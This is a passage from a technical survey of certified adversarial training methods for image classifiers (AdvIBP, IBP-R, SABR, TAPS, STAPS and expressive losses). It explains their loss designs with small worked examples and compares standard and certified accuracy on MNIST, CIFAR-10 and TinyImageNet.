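At 8/255, the larger network reached 47.14% standard and 33.43% certified accuracy, verified with IBP alone. Gowal and colleagues had certified 32.04% with an exact solver. At 2/255, AdvIBP reached only 59.39% standard and 48.34% certified accuracy. Fan and Li suspected that minimising the IBP loss had used up too much of the network's capacity, the same over-regularization that affects plain IBP training.

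A better verifier might certify more images than these figures show. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP certified 91.77% of all test images for the largest AdvIBP network, while the tighter DeepZ bounds certified 94.3% of a random sample of 1,000. The attack term had made the network somewhat more robust than interval bounds could prove.

### IBP-R: a larger attack and a penalty

By 2022, verifiers based on branch and bound had become much faster, and De Palma and colleagues designed a training method for them. IBP-R, short for IBP regularization, keeps two ideas from COLT, an enlarged attack region and a penalty on unstable ReLUs, but drops the zonotopes and the stages. Its loss at full strength is

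attack loss over an enlarged box + ρ · Σ ½·(−l)·u + a small penalty on the size of the weights.

The sum covers every unstable ReLU in the network and any output whose bounds include 0. IBP computes l and u with explicit formulas in the weights, so gradients can pass through them to every layer, and the whole network trains at once. As in IBP training, the loss starts as the clean loss and the radius grows from 0.

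The enlarged box makes the network robust by a wider margin, which leaves room for error in verification. At a target radius of 2/255, the attack may change each pixel value by up to 2.1 times that radius, and at 8/255 by up to 1.7 times. COLT had used factors between 1.05 and about 1.5.

The penalty makes the verifier's approximation of each ReLU more accurate. ½·(−l)·u is the area of the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, which is half the area of COLT's parallelogram. In the two-input network, without enlarging the box, the triangle's area is 2 for h1 and 1.125 for h2. A neuron that is on throughout the box adds nothing to the penalty, however wide its range. The IBP loss would still push the network to narrow that range if the range widened the output bound. So IBP-R uses interval arithmetic to make ReLUs easier to analyse, without requiring the final interval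 bound to prove the image robust.

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues had already published a method that combined PGD with a penalty on unstable ReLUs, but it certified only 45.93% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. IBP-R certified 61.97%, though part of the gain may come from the better verifier. De Palma and colleagues also tried switching off the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeded, since such an image cannot be certified. At 8/255 this raised standard accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% but slightly lowered certified accuracy, and at 2/255 it brought no benefit.

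### Results at two radii

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The IBP figures are for an improved training recipe that Shi and colleagues published in 2021, as reported by De Palma and colleagues. The COLT figures come from their faster version of COLT and a branch-and-bound verifier. Balunovic and Vechev themselves reported 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy for COLT at 2/255, and 51.7% and 27.5% at 8/255.

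| Method | Parameters | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 17 million | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.28% | 34.42% |
| AdvIBP | 17 million | 59.39% | 48.34% | 47.14% | 33.43% |
| COLT | 2.1 million | 78.37% | 61.88% | 51.94% | 28.73% |
| IBP-R | 2.1 million | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% |

At a radius of 2/255, COLT and IBP-R had certified accuracy about nine percentage points higher than IBP and standard accuracy (on unmodified images) more than 11 points higher, with networks an eighth of the size. The difference between COLT and IBP-R is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but IBP-R trained in under a third of the time COLT took. At 8/255, both were still about three points better than IBP in standard accuracy but roughly six points worse in certified accuracy. AdvIBP, whose optimizer increasingly favours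 the IBP loss, performed similarly to IBP at 8/255 and did not improve on it at 2/255.

De Palma and colleagues conjectured that IBP-R would be more competitive at 8/255 with a larger network, but size probably isn't the whole explanation. Fan and Li also trained a four-layer network with only 471,000 parameters at that radius. Its certified accuracy was 29.69% with AdvIBP and 29.24% with CROWN-IBP, which trains on guaranteed bounds. Both figures are slightly higher than those for COLT and IBP-R, which used more than four times as many parameters and a much stronger verifier, although the smaller network's standard accuracy was only 40% to 42%.

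## How does SABR train on a small box around an attack?

None of the first hybrid methods did well at both radii on CIFAR-10. In 2022, Müller and colleagues proposed a simpler combination that did, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). SABR keeps IBP because it gives a loss that gradient descent can minimize, but applies it to a much smaller box than the full box of perturbations the network must withstand. An attack determines where the small box goes inside the large one.

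### The algorithm

For a training image x with true class y, SABR does the following.

1. Run PGD in the full box of radius ε and keep the point x* that it returns.
2. Set the radius of the small box to λε, where the subselection ratio λ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* to the nearest point x' in the box of radius ε − λε around x.
4. Propagate the box with centre x' and radius λε through the network with IBP, which gives an upper bound on every Δᵢ.
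5. Put these bounds into the cross-entropy formula and update the weights to reduce the result.

A small box centred on x* could stick out of the large box, since PGD often ends at the edge. Step 3 shifts the small box back inside, moving it by at most λε in each coordinate, so it still contains x*. Both boxes are narrower for pixels near the ends of the brightness scale. For example, a completely black pixel can only become brighter, so its allowed range is half as wide as usual, and SABR halves the width of the small box there too.

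SABR runs its attack in input space, before computing any bounds, so it doesn't need COLT's stages and trains all the layers at once. Müller and colleagues used eight PGD steps, the first four of size ε/2 and the rest much smaller. Training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 took them about seven hours on one GPU.

At λ = 0, the small box shrinks to the point x*, and SABR is ordinary adversarial training. At λ = 1, step 3 leaves x as the only possible centre, so the small box is the whole box and SABR is IBP training. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for a given network and attack point, the loss rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as λ grows. Each smaller box lies inside every larger one, so enlarging the box cannot lower the interval bound.

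The bound improves quickly in the two-input network. Suppose PGD has found the true worst case, (0.5, 1), where Δ = −0.5. With λ = 0.2, the small box has radius 0.2 and its centre must lie in the box of radius 0.8, so step 3 moves the attack point to (0.5, 0.8). The inputs to the two ReLUs then have centres 1.3 and 0.9 and radii 0.4 and 0.3. Both neurons are on throughout the small box, so the ReLUs change nothing. The bound on Δ has centre 1.3 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.6 and radius 0.7, so its upper end is 0.1.

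| λ | Centre of the small box | Upper bound on Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.2 | 0.598 |
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.744 |
| 1 (IBP) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.313 |

At λ = 0.1 the bound is negative, so the training loss no longer counts this robust input as a possible error. The bound is still 0.3 above the true maximum, but training pushes the network to widen its margin far less than IBP does.

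Every value in the table is at least as high as the true worst case of −0.5, because the small box contains the attack point and the interval bound is therefore at least as high as Δ at that point. When PGD finds the worst input in the large box, SABR's loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for that image.

### When the attack misses

PGD may miss that input and stall at (−0.5, −0.5), where both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. With λ = 0.1, the small box then runs from −0.6 to −0.4 in both coordinates. The inputs to the ReLUs lie in [−1.2, −0.8] and [−0.9, −0.6], so both neurons output 0 over the whole small box. SABR therefore computes an upper bound of −1 on Δ, which is unsound because the true maximum over the large box is −0.5. Its loss is 0.313, whereas a sound bound would give a loss of at least 0.474.

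Enlarging the small box gives some protection against a failed attack. In this case, λ would have to reach 0.625 before the bound rose to −0.5, and a box that large brings back much of the error SABR is meant to avoid. With a good attack at (0.5, 1), the bound already reaches IBP's value of 1 at λ = 0.5.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with λ = 0.1 the small box occupies only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the large box's volume. Covering the large box with small ones is infeasible because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method depends on the attack finding the right place for the small box.

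Müller and colleagues tested this on networks with two convolutional layers and one linear layer, which are small enough for an exact solver to find the true worst case. They compared that worst case with SABR's bound at λ = 0.1 on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a radius of 0.1. SABR's bound was often too low, but on average it was closer to the true worst case than the IBP bound or the result of a far stronger PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts for every rival class.

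They also changed parts of the method one at a time, using λ = 0.05 and the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255.

| Version | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Small box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Small box in a random place | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| One-step attack instead of PGD | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| No step 3, so the box may stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |
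| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

A small box in the wrong place helps little with certification. Placing it with an attack more than doubles certified accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by two to four points. Using an attack at all matters much more than its quality, since a single gradient step loses only about three points. Step 3 makes too small a difference to mean much on 1,000 images. In the last row, tighter bounds produced worse networks, as Jovanović and colleagues had found for full-sized boxes.

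### ReLU shrinking

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found it worthwhile to lower the bounds further by changing how IBP treats unstable ReLUs. An unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] can output anything from 0 to u. ReLU shrinking multiplies the centre and radius of this output interval by 0.8, which gives [0, 0.8u]. Neurons that are on or off throughout the small box keep their usual bounds.

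In the two-input network, shrinking has no effect at λ = 0.1 or 0.2 around (0.5, 1) because both neurons are on. Over the whole box, it would cut the range of h1 from [0, 2] to [0, 1.6] and the range of h2 from [0, 1.5] to [0, 1.2]. The bound on Δ would fall from 1 to 0.6.

The part of the interval that shrinking removes includes values that h1 can reach, since h1 is 2 at the input (1, 1). Shrinking is therefore another source of unsoundness, and a more radical one than a failed attack. The small box always contains the attack point, but with shrinking the computed bound may fall below the value of Δ that the attack found. Shrinking also means that SABR with λ = 1 is no longer the same as IBP training. Among the main published results, only the network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 uses shrinking.

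### Why the error falls faster than the box

A smaller box gives a smaller output interval. Müller and colleagues argue that the output radius shrinks more than proportionally, so a box with one tenth the radius would give an output radius less than one tenth as large. Their Theorem 4.1 gives a condition under which this holds.

Linear layers can't be the reason, since their output radius is exactly proportional to their input radius. The effect has to come from the ReLUs. Neurons that are off throughout the box contribute nothing to the output radius, and those that are on throughout keep their input radius r. An unstable neuron whose input interval has centre c has an output radius of (c + r)/2, which grows half as fast as r. Averaged over many neurons with different centres, the rate at which the output radius grows with r is

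½ · (share of unstable neurons) + (share of neurons that are on throughout).

As the box grows, each neuron that switches from off to unstable adds ½ to the sum, and each that switches from on to unstable subtracts ½. If the centres are spread symmetrically around 0, the two effects cancel, and the mean output radius is always half the input radius. Earlier work on IBP training assumed this symmetry. Theorem 4.1 instead assumes that, for every z > 0, a centre at −z is more likely than one at +z. More neurons then switch from off to unstable than from on to unstable, so the mean output radius grows faster than linearly.

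For example, take four neurons, three with centre −1 and one with centre +1. At an input radius of 1, only the positive neuron contributes, and the mean output radius is 0.25. At an input radius of 2, all four are unstable. The three negative neurons each have an output radius of 0.5 and the positive one has 1.5, so the mean is 0.75. Doubling the input radius therefore triples the mean output radius. If the density of centres is constant on each side of 0 but higher on the negative side, the mean output radius grows quadratically over that range.

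The evidence for the assumption is reasonable but incomplete. In the trained CIFAR-10 networks that Müller and colleagues examined, between 63% and 74% of ReLUs were off at an unmodified image, so negative inputs were more common overall. The theorem requires them to be more common at every distance from 0, which these counts can't establish. The theorem also covers only the average over a single ReLU layer. The behavior of a deep network depends on how its layers combine, and the evidence for that is experimental. In networks trained with IBP or SABR, the IBP loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box. In a network trained with PGD, it grew only slightly faster than linearly, which the researchers attribute to the network's many unstable ReLUs. Once most neurons are unstable, few are left to become unstable as the box grows, so the growth in each layer is nearly linear.

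Interval bounds don't always grow faster than linearly. In the two-input network around (0.5, 1), both neurons stay on until λ reaches 0.5, and until then the bound grows linearly, as 3λ − 0.5. The theorem describes networks in which many neurons are off and a larger box would turn them on, and certified training tends to produce such networks.

The theorem matters because the IBP loss splits into a centre term and a radius term. The centre of SABR's interval is roughly the logit difference at a point close to the attack, and reducing λ barely weakens the centre term. The radius, which causes the over-regularization, shrinks more than in proportion to λ.

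### Inside the trained networks

If SABR relaxes the conflict between accuracy and provability, the gradient of its loss should align more closely with that of the ordinary loss. Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by comparing gradients across the whole test set, in one network trained with IBP and another trained with SABR at λ = 0.05. The cosine similarity with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unmodified images was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. With the gradient of the loss on attacked images, it was 0.91 for SABR and 0.80 for IBP. SABR's high similarity to the attack loss is expected, since its own loss starts from an attack point. The improvement on unmodified images is more informative, but each method's gradients were computed on the network trained with that method, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the weights.

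The ReLUs change similarly. The table gives the share of neurons that are active on an unmodified image and the share that are unstable over the full box according to interval bounds.

| Training | On at the image | Unstable over the full box |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

SABR keeps almost as many neurons in use as adversarial training. Its network has about three times as many unstable ReLUs as the IBP network, which makes verification harder, but still only a small fraction of the number in the PGD network. Training on a small box evidently also tightens the bounds over the large box, although the loss never includes it.

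The weights are harder to interpret. In the first layer, the average factor by which a box grows was 4.56 for PGD training, 0.73 for SABR and 0.64 for IBP, so both methods that use intervals keep the early growth small. In the last layer, the factor was 40 for PGD, 34 for SABR and 97 for IBP. The IBP figure may be high because the box is so small after the earlier layers that the last layer can have large weights.

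Over the full box, the SABR network had a much higher IBP loss than the IBP network. Over the small box used in SABR training, its IBP loss was much lower than the loss in IBP training. Tighter DeepPoly bounds substantially reduced the SABR network's loss but not the IBP network's, because the IBP network's interval bounds already had little error. The SABR network is therefore more robust than interval bounds can prove. As λ falls, IBP certifies fewer images, while a strong verifier may certify more.

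### The original results

Müller and colleagues trained CNN7 with SABR and verified it with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. They compared the results with those of Shi and colleagues' IBP recipe on the same architecture. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | λ | IBP standard | IBP certified | SABR standard | SABR certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
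| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 98.84% | 97.95% | 99.23% | 98.22% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 28.85% | 20.46% |

SABR improved on IBP in every column, but the gains varied greatly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose by 12 points and certified accuracy by 10. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about three points and certified accuracy by only 0.16. The best λ at 8/255 was 0.7, so the training was close to plain IBP.

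The comparison of certified accuracy favours SABR somewhat, because the published IBP figures came from interval bounds and the SABR figures from MN-BaB, a much more powerful verifier. Müller and colleagues therefore also ran MN-BaB on the earlier networks they could obtain. At 8/255, it certified 35.30% of test images for the IBP network and 35.25% for a SABR network. SABR's small advantage in certified accuracy disappeared, but its three-point advantage in standard accuracy remained.

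At 2/255, the IBP network was not available, but a network trained with CROWN-IBP was. MN-BaB raised that network's certified accuracy from the published 53.97% to 58.19%, so nearly half of its deficit against SABR came from the weaker verifier. A stronger verifier could not have closed the rest of the gap, because even the network's adversarial accuracy, 59.58%, was below the 62.57% that MN-BaB certified for SABR.

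Compared with the earlier hybrids, SABR instead gained more at the larger radius. At 2/255, it was only about a point better than IBP-R in both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was more than seven points higher than that of COLT or IBP-R, though some of this may be due to the smaller networks used for those two methods. SABR was still the first of these methods to match IBP's certified accuracy at the larger radius while keeping the hybrids' accuracy at the smaller one. Changing a single number, λ, was enough to move between the two. Kaulen and colleagues later gained more than a point in both standard and certified accuracy at 2/255 by retuning SABR.

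### Small boxes for other tasks

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted SABR to attackers who must apply the same change, called a universal change, to many images. For each image, they placed small boxes at the changes PGD had found for other images in the batch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised standard accuracy from SABR's 52.38% to 63.12% but lowered certified accuracy against universal changes from 41.57% to 39.88%. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, reported a preliminary test on variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a probability distribution and reconstruct it from a sample. Using a box of one tenth the radius reduced the ordinary reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

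## How does TAPS bound one part of a network and attack the rest?

SABR shrinks the input box but still uses interval arithmetic in every layer, so the error keeps multiplying through to the output. Mao and colleagues proposed TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*. It splits the network in two and uses intervals only in the first part. IBP passes the full input box through the early layers, and PGD then searches the resulting box of internal activations for the values that lead to the worst outputs from the remaining layers. COLT had also attacked inside a bounded region, but it had to freeze the bounded layers, whereas TAPS trains both parts together.

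### A deeper example

In the two-input network, only a linear layer follows the ReLUs, so an attack after the first layer would find the same value as IBP. A second hidden layer makes the difference visible:

u = ReLU(h1 + h2), v = ReLU(2·h2), Δ = u − v − 1.

Since h1 and h2 are never negative, the new ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so u is h1 + h2, v is 2·h2, and Δ is still h1 − h2 − 1. The deeper network computes the same function as before, and its true maximum over the box is still −0.5.

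The interval bound still gets worse. The first layer gives h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1.5], as before. The second layer gives u in [0, 3.5] and v in [0, 3], so the upper limit on Δ is 3.5 − 0 − 1 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the shallower version. To reach 2.5, h2 would have to be 1.5 in the formula for u and 0 in the formula for v at the same time.

This mistake cannot occur in an attack, because an attack tries one pair of values for h1 and h2 at a time. Inside the box, Δ rises with h1 and falls with h2, so a successful attack ends at the corner (2, 0), where Δ is 1.0, the TAPS estimate. This estimate still contains the first layer's error, but the second layer adds no further error.

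A weaker attack would give an even better estimate here. Suppose PGD starts at the centre of the box, (1, 0.75), and takes a single step of 0.5 to (1.5, 0.25), where Δ is 0.25. This is 0.75 below the maximum over the box, which cancels half of the 1.5 that the intervals added. TAPS relies on this kind of partial cancellation between an overestimate in the early layers and an underestimate in the late ones, but nothing guarantees the right balance. At the centre, Δ is −0.75, so an attack that never left its starting point would give a value below the true maximum. The TAPS estimate can't exceed the IBP bound, but it can be above or below the true maximum, so the loss is unsound.

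### Passing gradients through the attack

To train the early layers as well, TAPS needs the derivative of the attack point with respect to the limits of the box. COLT lacked this derivative. Mao and colleagues supply an artificial one, called the gradient connector.

TAPS first assumes that each coordinate of the attack point depends only on the bounds of its own neuron. For a one-step attack this is exact, apart from the random start, because PGD moves every coordinate by a fixed amount and clips it to its own range. With more steps, clipping one coordinate can change the gradient for the others, so the assumption is only approximate.

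It remains to decide how much of a coordinate's gradient each limit receives. If z is the neuron's value at the attack point, the weight for the lower limit is

max(0, 1 − (z − lower) / (c · (upper − lower))),

and the weight for the upper limit is its mirror image. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the type of connector.

As c approaches 0, the formula becomes the binary connector, which gives a limit of the box the whole gradient if the attack point lies exactly on it and none otherwise. This is the natural choice because it is a valid derivative of the clipping step, but attack points often lie inside the box, and the early layers receive no gradient from those points. The binary connector is also unstable. If the loss peaks exactly at a limit, that limit gets the whole gradient, but widening the box slightly leaves it with none.

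With c = 1, the connector is linear, and each limit receives more gradient the closer it is to the attack point. For h1 = 1.5 in the range [0, 2], the upper limit receives 0.75 of the gradient and the lower limit 0.25. In this example, a larger h1 raises the loss, so training pushes both limits down. Lowering the upper limit helps exclude the damaging value, but lowering the lower limit only widens the box.

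The rectified linear connector, with c strictly between 0 and 1, is a compromise, and TAPS uses c = 0.5. With this value, the upper limit in the same case gets a weight of 0.5 and the lower one gets 0. If c were smaller, values in a band around the middle of the range would pass no gradient to either limit, and if it were larger, they would pass some to both. Both bands disappear only at c = 0.5, which is presumably what Mao and colleagues mean by a "smooth and unique connection" on their conference poster. When a neuron's two limits coincide, each gets a weight of 0.5, so the full gradient passes through.

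The researchers checked this choice by training with different values of c and measuring standard accuracy and TAPS accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly at every attack point inside the internal box. The binary connector did poorly on both measures, and TAPS accuracy peaked at c = 0.5.

### A separate attack for each rival class

With more than two classes, a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can overlook an error even if it finds the exact maximum. Suppose there are two rival classes and the box contains three kinds of point, with these logit differences:

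| Point | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Loss | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.033 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | −3 | 0.875 | no |
| C | −3 | 0.3 | 0.875 | no |

The loss is highest at A, where both rival classes score close to the true class but neither exceeds it. An attack that perfectly maximized the loss would return A and miss both misclassifications.

TAPS instead runs one attack per rival class, each maximising a single Δᵢ, and puts all the maxima into the cross-entropy formula together. Here both maxima are 0.3, and the loss is 1.308. No single point has both values, so this step can overestimate the worst case, as IBP does when it bounds each rival separately. But the estimate matches the condition the verifier has to prove, which is that every Δᵢ stays below 0 over the whole box.

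Mao and colleagues compared single and separate attacks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Separate attacks raised certified accuracy from 92.91% to 93.03% with three ReLU layers in the attacked part, and from 92.41% to 92.70% with six. These gains are small for so many extra attacks, and stability seems to be the stronger reason for using them. With only one ReLU layer in the attacked part, training with a single attack collapsed every time they tried it, ending at a standard accuracy of 31.47%. Separate attacks reached 97.94% standard and 93.62% certified accuracy there, the best certified result for that radius.

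The strength of each attack matters much less. On the same task, one step from one starting point gave a certified accuracy of 93.36%, and 100 steps from each of three starting points gave 93.55%. All eight combinations tested fell between 93.15% and 93.62%, with no steady improvement as the attack got stronger. Standard accuracy was slightly higher with the one-step attack, at 98.22% against 97.99%. The attacked part contained only one ReLU layer in these runs, and a single step may get close to the maximum in such a shallow network. The test doesn't show that weak attacks are enough when most of the network lies behind the split.

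### Multiplying the two losses

The TAPS loss alone does not produce networks that a verifier can handle. On MNIST at 0.3 it gave a standard accuracy of 98.5%, but the verifier certified only 17.5% of the images that it got through in two days. TAPS therefore minimises a product:

training loss = TAPS loss · IBP loss.

The product of the two losses is small if either loss is small. Mao and colleagues interpret this as requiring each image to be provable with either plain interval bounds (IBP) or TAPS bounds, so easy images can meet the IBP requirement and harder ones the less strict TAPS requirement. In practice, they average each loss over a batch of images before multiplying, which makes the gradient less noisy. The either-or interpretation then holds only loosely, because each average includes both easy and hard images.

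By the product rule, the gradient is

IBP loss · (gradient of TAPS loss) + TAPS loss · (gradient of IBP loss).

Mao and colleagues multiply the first term by 2w/(1 + w) and the second by 2/(1 + w), where w is the weight on TAPS. With w = 1 this is the ordinary product rule. Their default is w = 5, which makes the factors 5/3 and 1/3. In the deeper example, the TAPS loss is 1.313 and the IBP loss is 2.579, so the TAPS gradient is multiplied by about 4.3 and the IBP gradient by about 0.44. The weighted gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of 5·ln(TAPS loss) + ln(IBP loss), so a 1% cut in the TAPS loss counts about as much as a 5% cut in the IBP loss.

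On MNIST at 0.3, raising w from 1 to 20 increased standard accuracy from 97.86% to 98.75%. Certified accuracy peaked at 93.62% with w = 5 and fell to 82.67% with w = 20, while verification time rose steeply. The choice of w mattered less on TinyImageNet, where every w from 5 to 20 gave a certified accuracy between 20.4% and 20.9%.

TAPS uses the product only after the perturbation radius reaches its target. While the radius is growing, TAPS trains on the IBP loss plus a penalty, taken from Shi and colleagues' recipe, that keeps the bounds stable.

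### Where to split the network

The main setting in TAPS is where to split the network. TAPS is the same as IBP training when the attacked part contains none of CNN7's six ReLU layers. When it contains all six, intervals cover at most the first linear layer. Mao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at every split and verified each one with MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier used for SABR.

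| ReLU layers attacked | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Certified by IBP alone, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP training) | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% |
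| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% |

At 2/255, attacking more of the network raised standard accuracy at every step. Certified accuracy, measured with MN-BaB, rose by more than five points. Over the same range, the share of images that interval bounds could certify fell by more than half, so plain IBP training would have looked best with IBP as the verifier. The two verifiers differed even more on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. With four ReLU layers attacked, interval bounds certified 4.75% of the test images and MN-BaB certified 98.03%.

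This pattern does not hold at 8/255. One attacked ReLU layer was slightly better than none, two were clearly worse, and certified accuracy never fully recovered with more. Mao and colleagues suspect that the IBP factor in the loss starts to dominate at this radius and that an earlier split makes training harder. They have evidence for the second explanation. TAPS accuracy can be measured at a different split from the one used in training, and each network should outscore the others at its own training split. This was true at 2/255, but at 8/255 the network trained with one attacked ReLU layer had the highest TAPS accuracy at every split, including those used to train the other networks. Gradient descent had evidently failed to find better weights that existed for those splits.

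Even the gain from one attacked layer at 8/255 is doubtful. Over three repeated runs, certified accuracy averaged 34.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. This average is no better than the result of the single run with IBP training in the table.

On MNIST at 0.3, attacking one ReLU layer again gave the best certified accuracy, although attacking all six gave the highest standard accuracy, 98.88%. On TinyImageNet, the researchers tried attacking only one or two ReLU layers. Certified accuracy was 20.82% with one and 20.84% with two, and training with two took three times as long.

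### STAPS: a small box, then an attack

SABR and TAPS weaken the regularization in different places. SABR's smaller box weakens it in every layer, but the late layers still receive the accumulated interval error. A λ small enough to avoid over-regularizing the late layers may therefore regularize the early ones too little. TAPS weakens the regularization only in the layers after the split.

Mao and colleagues therefore combined TAPS with SABR in STAPS. STAPS uses IBP to pass SABR's small box, instead of the full one, through the early layers, then searches the resulting internal box with a further round of attacks, one per rival class. It also replaces the IBP loss in the product with the SABR loss.

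In the deeper example with λ = 0.1, SABR's small box around (0.5, 0.9) puts h1 in [1.2, 1.6] and h2 in [0.8, 1.1]. SABR continues with intervals and finds that u is at most 2.7 and v is at least 1.6, so Δ is at most 0.1. STAPS attacks instead and finds the corner (1.6, 0.8), where Δ is −0.2.

| Method | Estimate of the largest Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| STAPS, λ = 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.598 |
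| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.744 |
| TAPS | 1.0 | 1.313 |
| IBP | 2.5 | 2.579 |

These values assume that every attack succeeds. SABR improves on IBP far more than TAPS does in this network, partly because only one layer comes after the split, where TAPS uses an attack instead of interval bounds.

Measurements on trained networks support the argument that SABR and TAPS complement each other. Mao and colleagues compared the interval bound on the late layers with the value an attack finds there. A large difference means that training has not forced those layers into a form that suits interval arithmetic. The difference was much smaller in networks trained with SABR than with TAPS, and largest with STAPS. So SABR still regularizes the late layers heavily, despite its small box.

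### Results and training time

The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, for CNN7, as Mao and colleagues reported in 2023. The SABR figures come from earlier work by Müller and colleagues.

| Dataset and radius | SABR | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.19% / 98.39% | 99.15% / 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% / 93.40% | 97.94% / 93.62% | 98.53% / 93.51% |
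| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 75.09% / 61.56% | 79.76% / 62.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 52.82% / 34.65% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85% / 20.46% | 28.34% / 20.82% | 28.98% / 22.16% |

TAPS by itself does not improve on SABR. Its standard accuracy is lower in every row, by about four points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and its gains in certified accuracy are below half a point. STAPS does better, but only its result on TinyImageNet stands out, with 1.7 points more certified accuracy than SABR and no loss of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its lead in certified accuracy is 0.14 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.23 across three runs.

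STAPS kept its lead over SABR on TinyImageNet after retuning, though the lead shrank. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues averaged three runs of each method and found a certified accuracy of 22.03% for STAPS and 21.14% for SABR. On MNIST at 0.1, the easiest task, retuned TAPS certified 98.52% of test images, nearly matching the 98.53% certified by the 2026 method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Kaulen and colleagues left TAPS and STAPS out of their 2026 comparison, so neither has had the same search for better settings as SABR.

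Both methods need a lot of computation, mainly because of the separate attacks. CTBENCH gives a formula for the time per training step. Let T be the time for an ordinary step through the whole network, t the part of it spent in front of the split, K the number of classes and M the number of attack steps, including restarts. Then

TAPS: 2t + K·(M + 1)·(T − t), SABR: (M + 2)·T.

With ten classes and eight attack steps, SABR takes 10T. TAPS takes 10.8T if a tenth of the ordinary time is spent on layers after the split, but 46T if half of it is. TAPS got its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five ReLU layers attacked, so its most accurate split there is also one of the slowest. In CTBENCH, training at that split took about 31 hours on one GPU, compared with under seven for SABR. STAPS, with one ReLU layer attacked, took 12 to 13 hours.

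TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so it needs 200 attacks per image. The STAPS network with the best result there originally took ten days to train on one GPU, and Mao and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat all their experiments. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the combination improved on SABR, but say it was also more complex and had more overhead.

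## What happens if the attack loss and the bound loss are simply averaged?

STAPS needs a small box and two rounds of attacks for every image. In their 2023 paper on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues instead ran one attack and one IBP pass, and took a weighted average of the two losses. With well-chosen weights, this much simpler method roughly matched SABR and STAPS on CIFAR-10 and far exceeded their published results on TinyImageNet.

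### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of training losses expressive if a single number α, the over-approximation coefficient, controls it as follows.

- At α = 0 the loss equals the attack loss, and at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss.
- For every α in between, the loss lies between those two values.
- The loss changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

SABR fits this definition, with its subselection ratio λ as α, as long as ReLU shrinking is off, but most of the other hybrids don't. The mixture that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 starts from the clean loss, which can be lower than the attack loss. TAPS can move its split only by whole layers, so its loss changes in jumps. AdvIBP has no parameter like α, since it recalculates its mixing weights throughout training.

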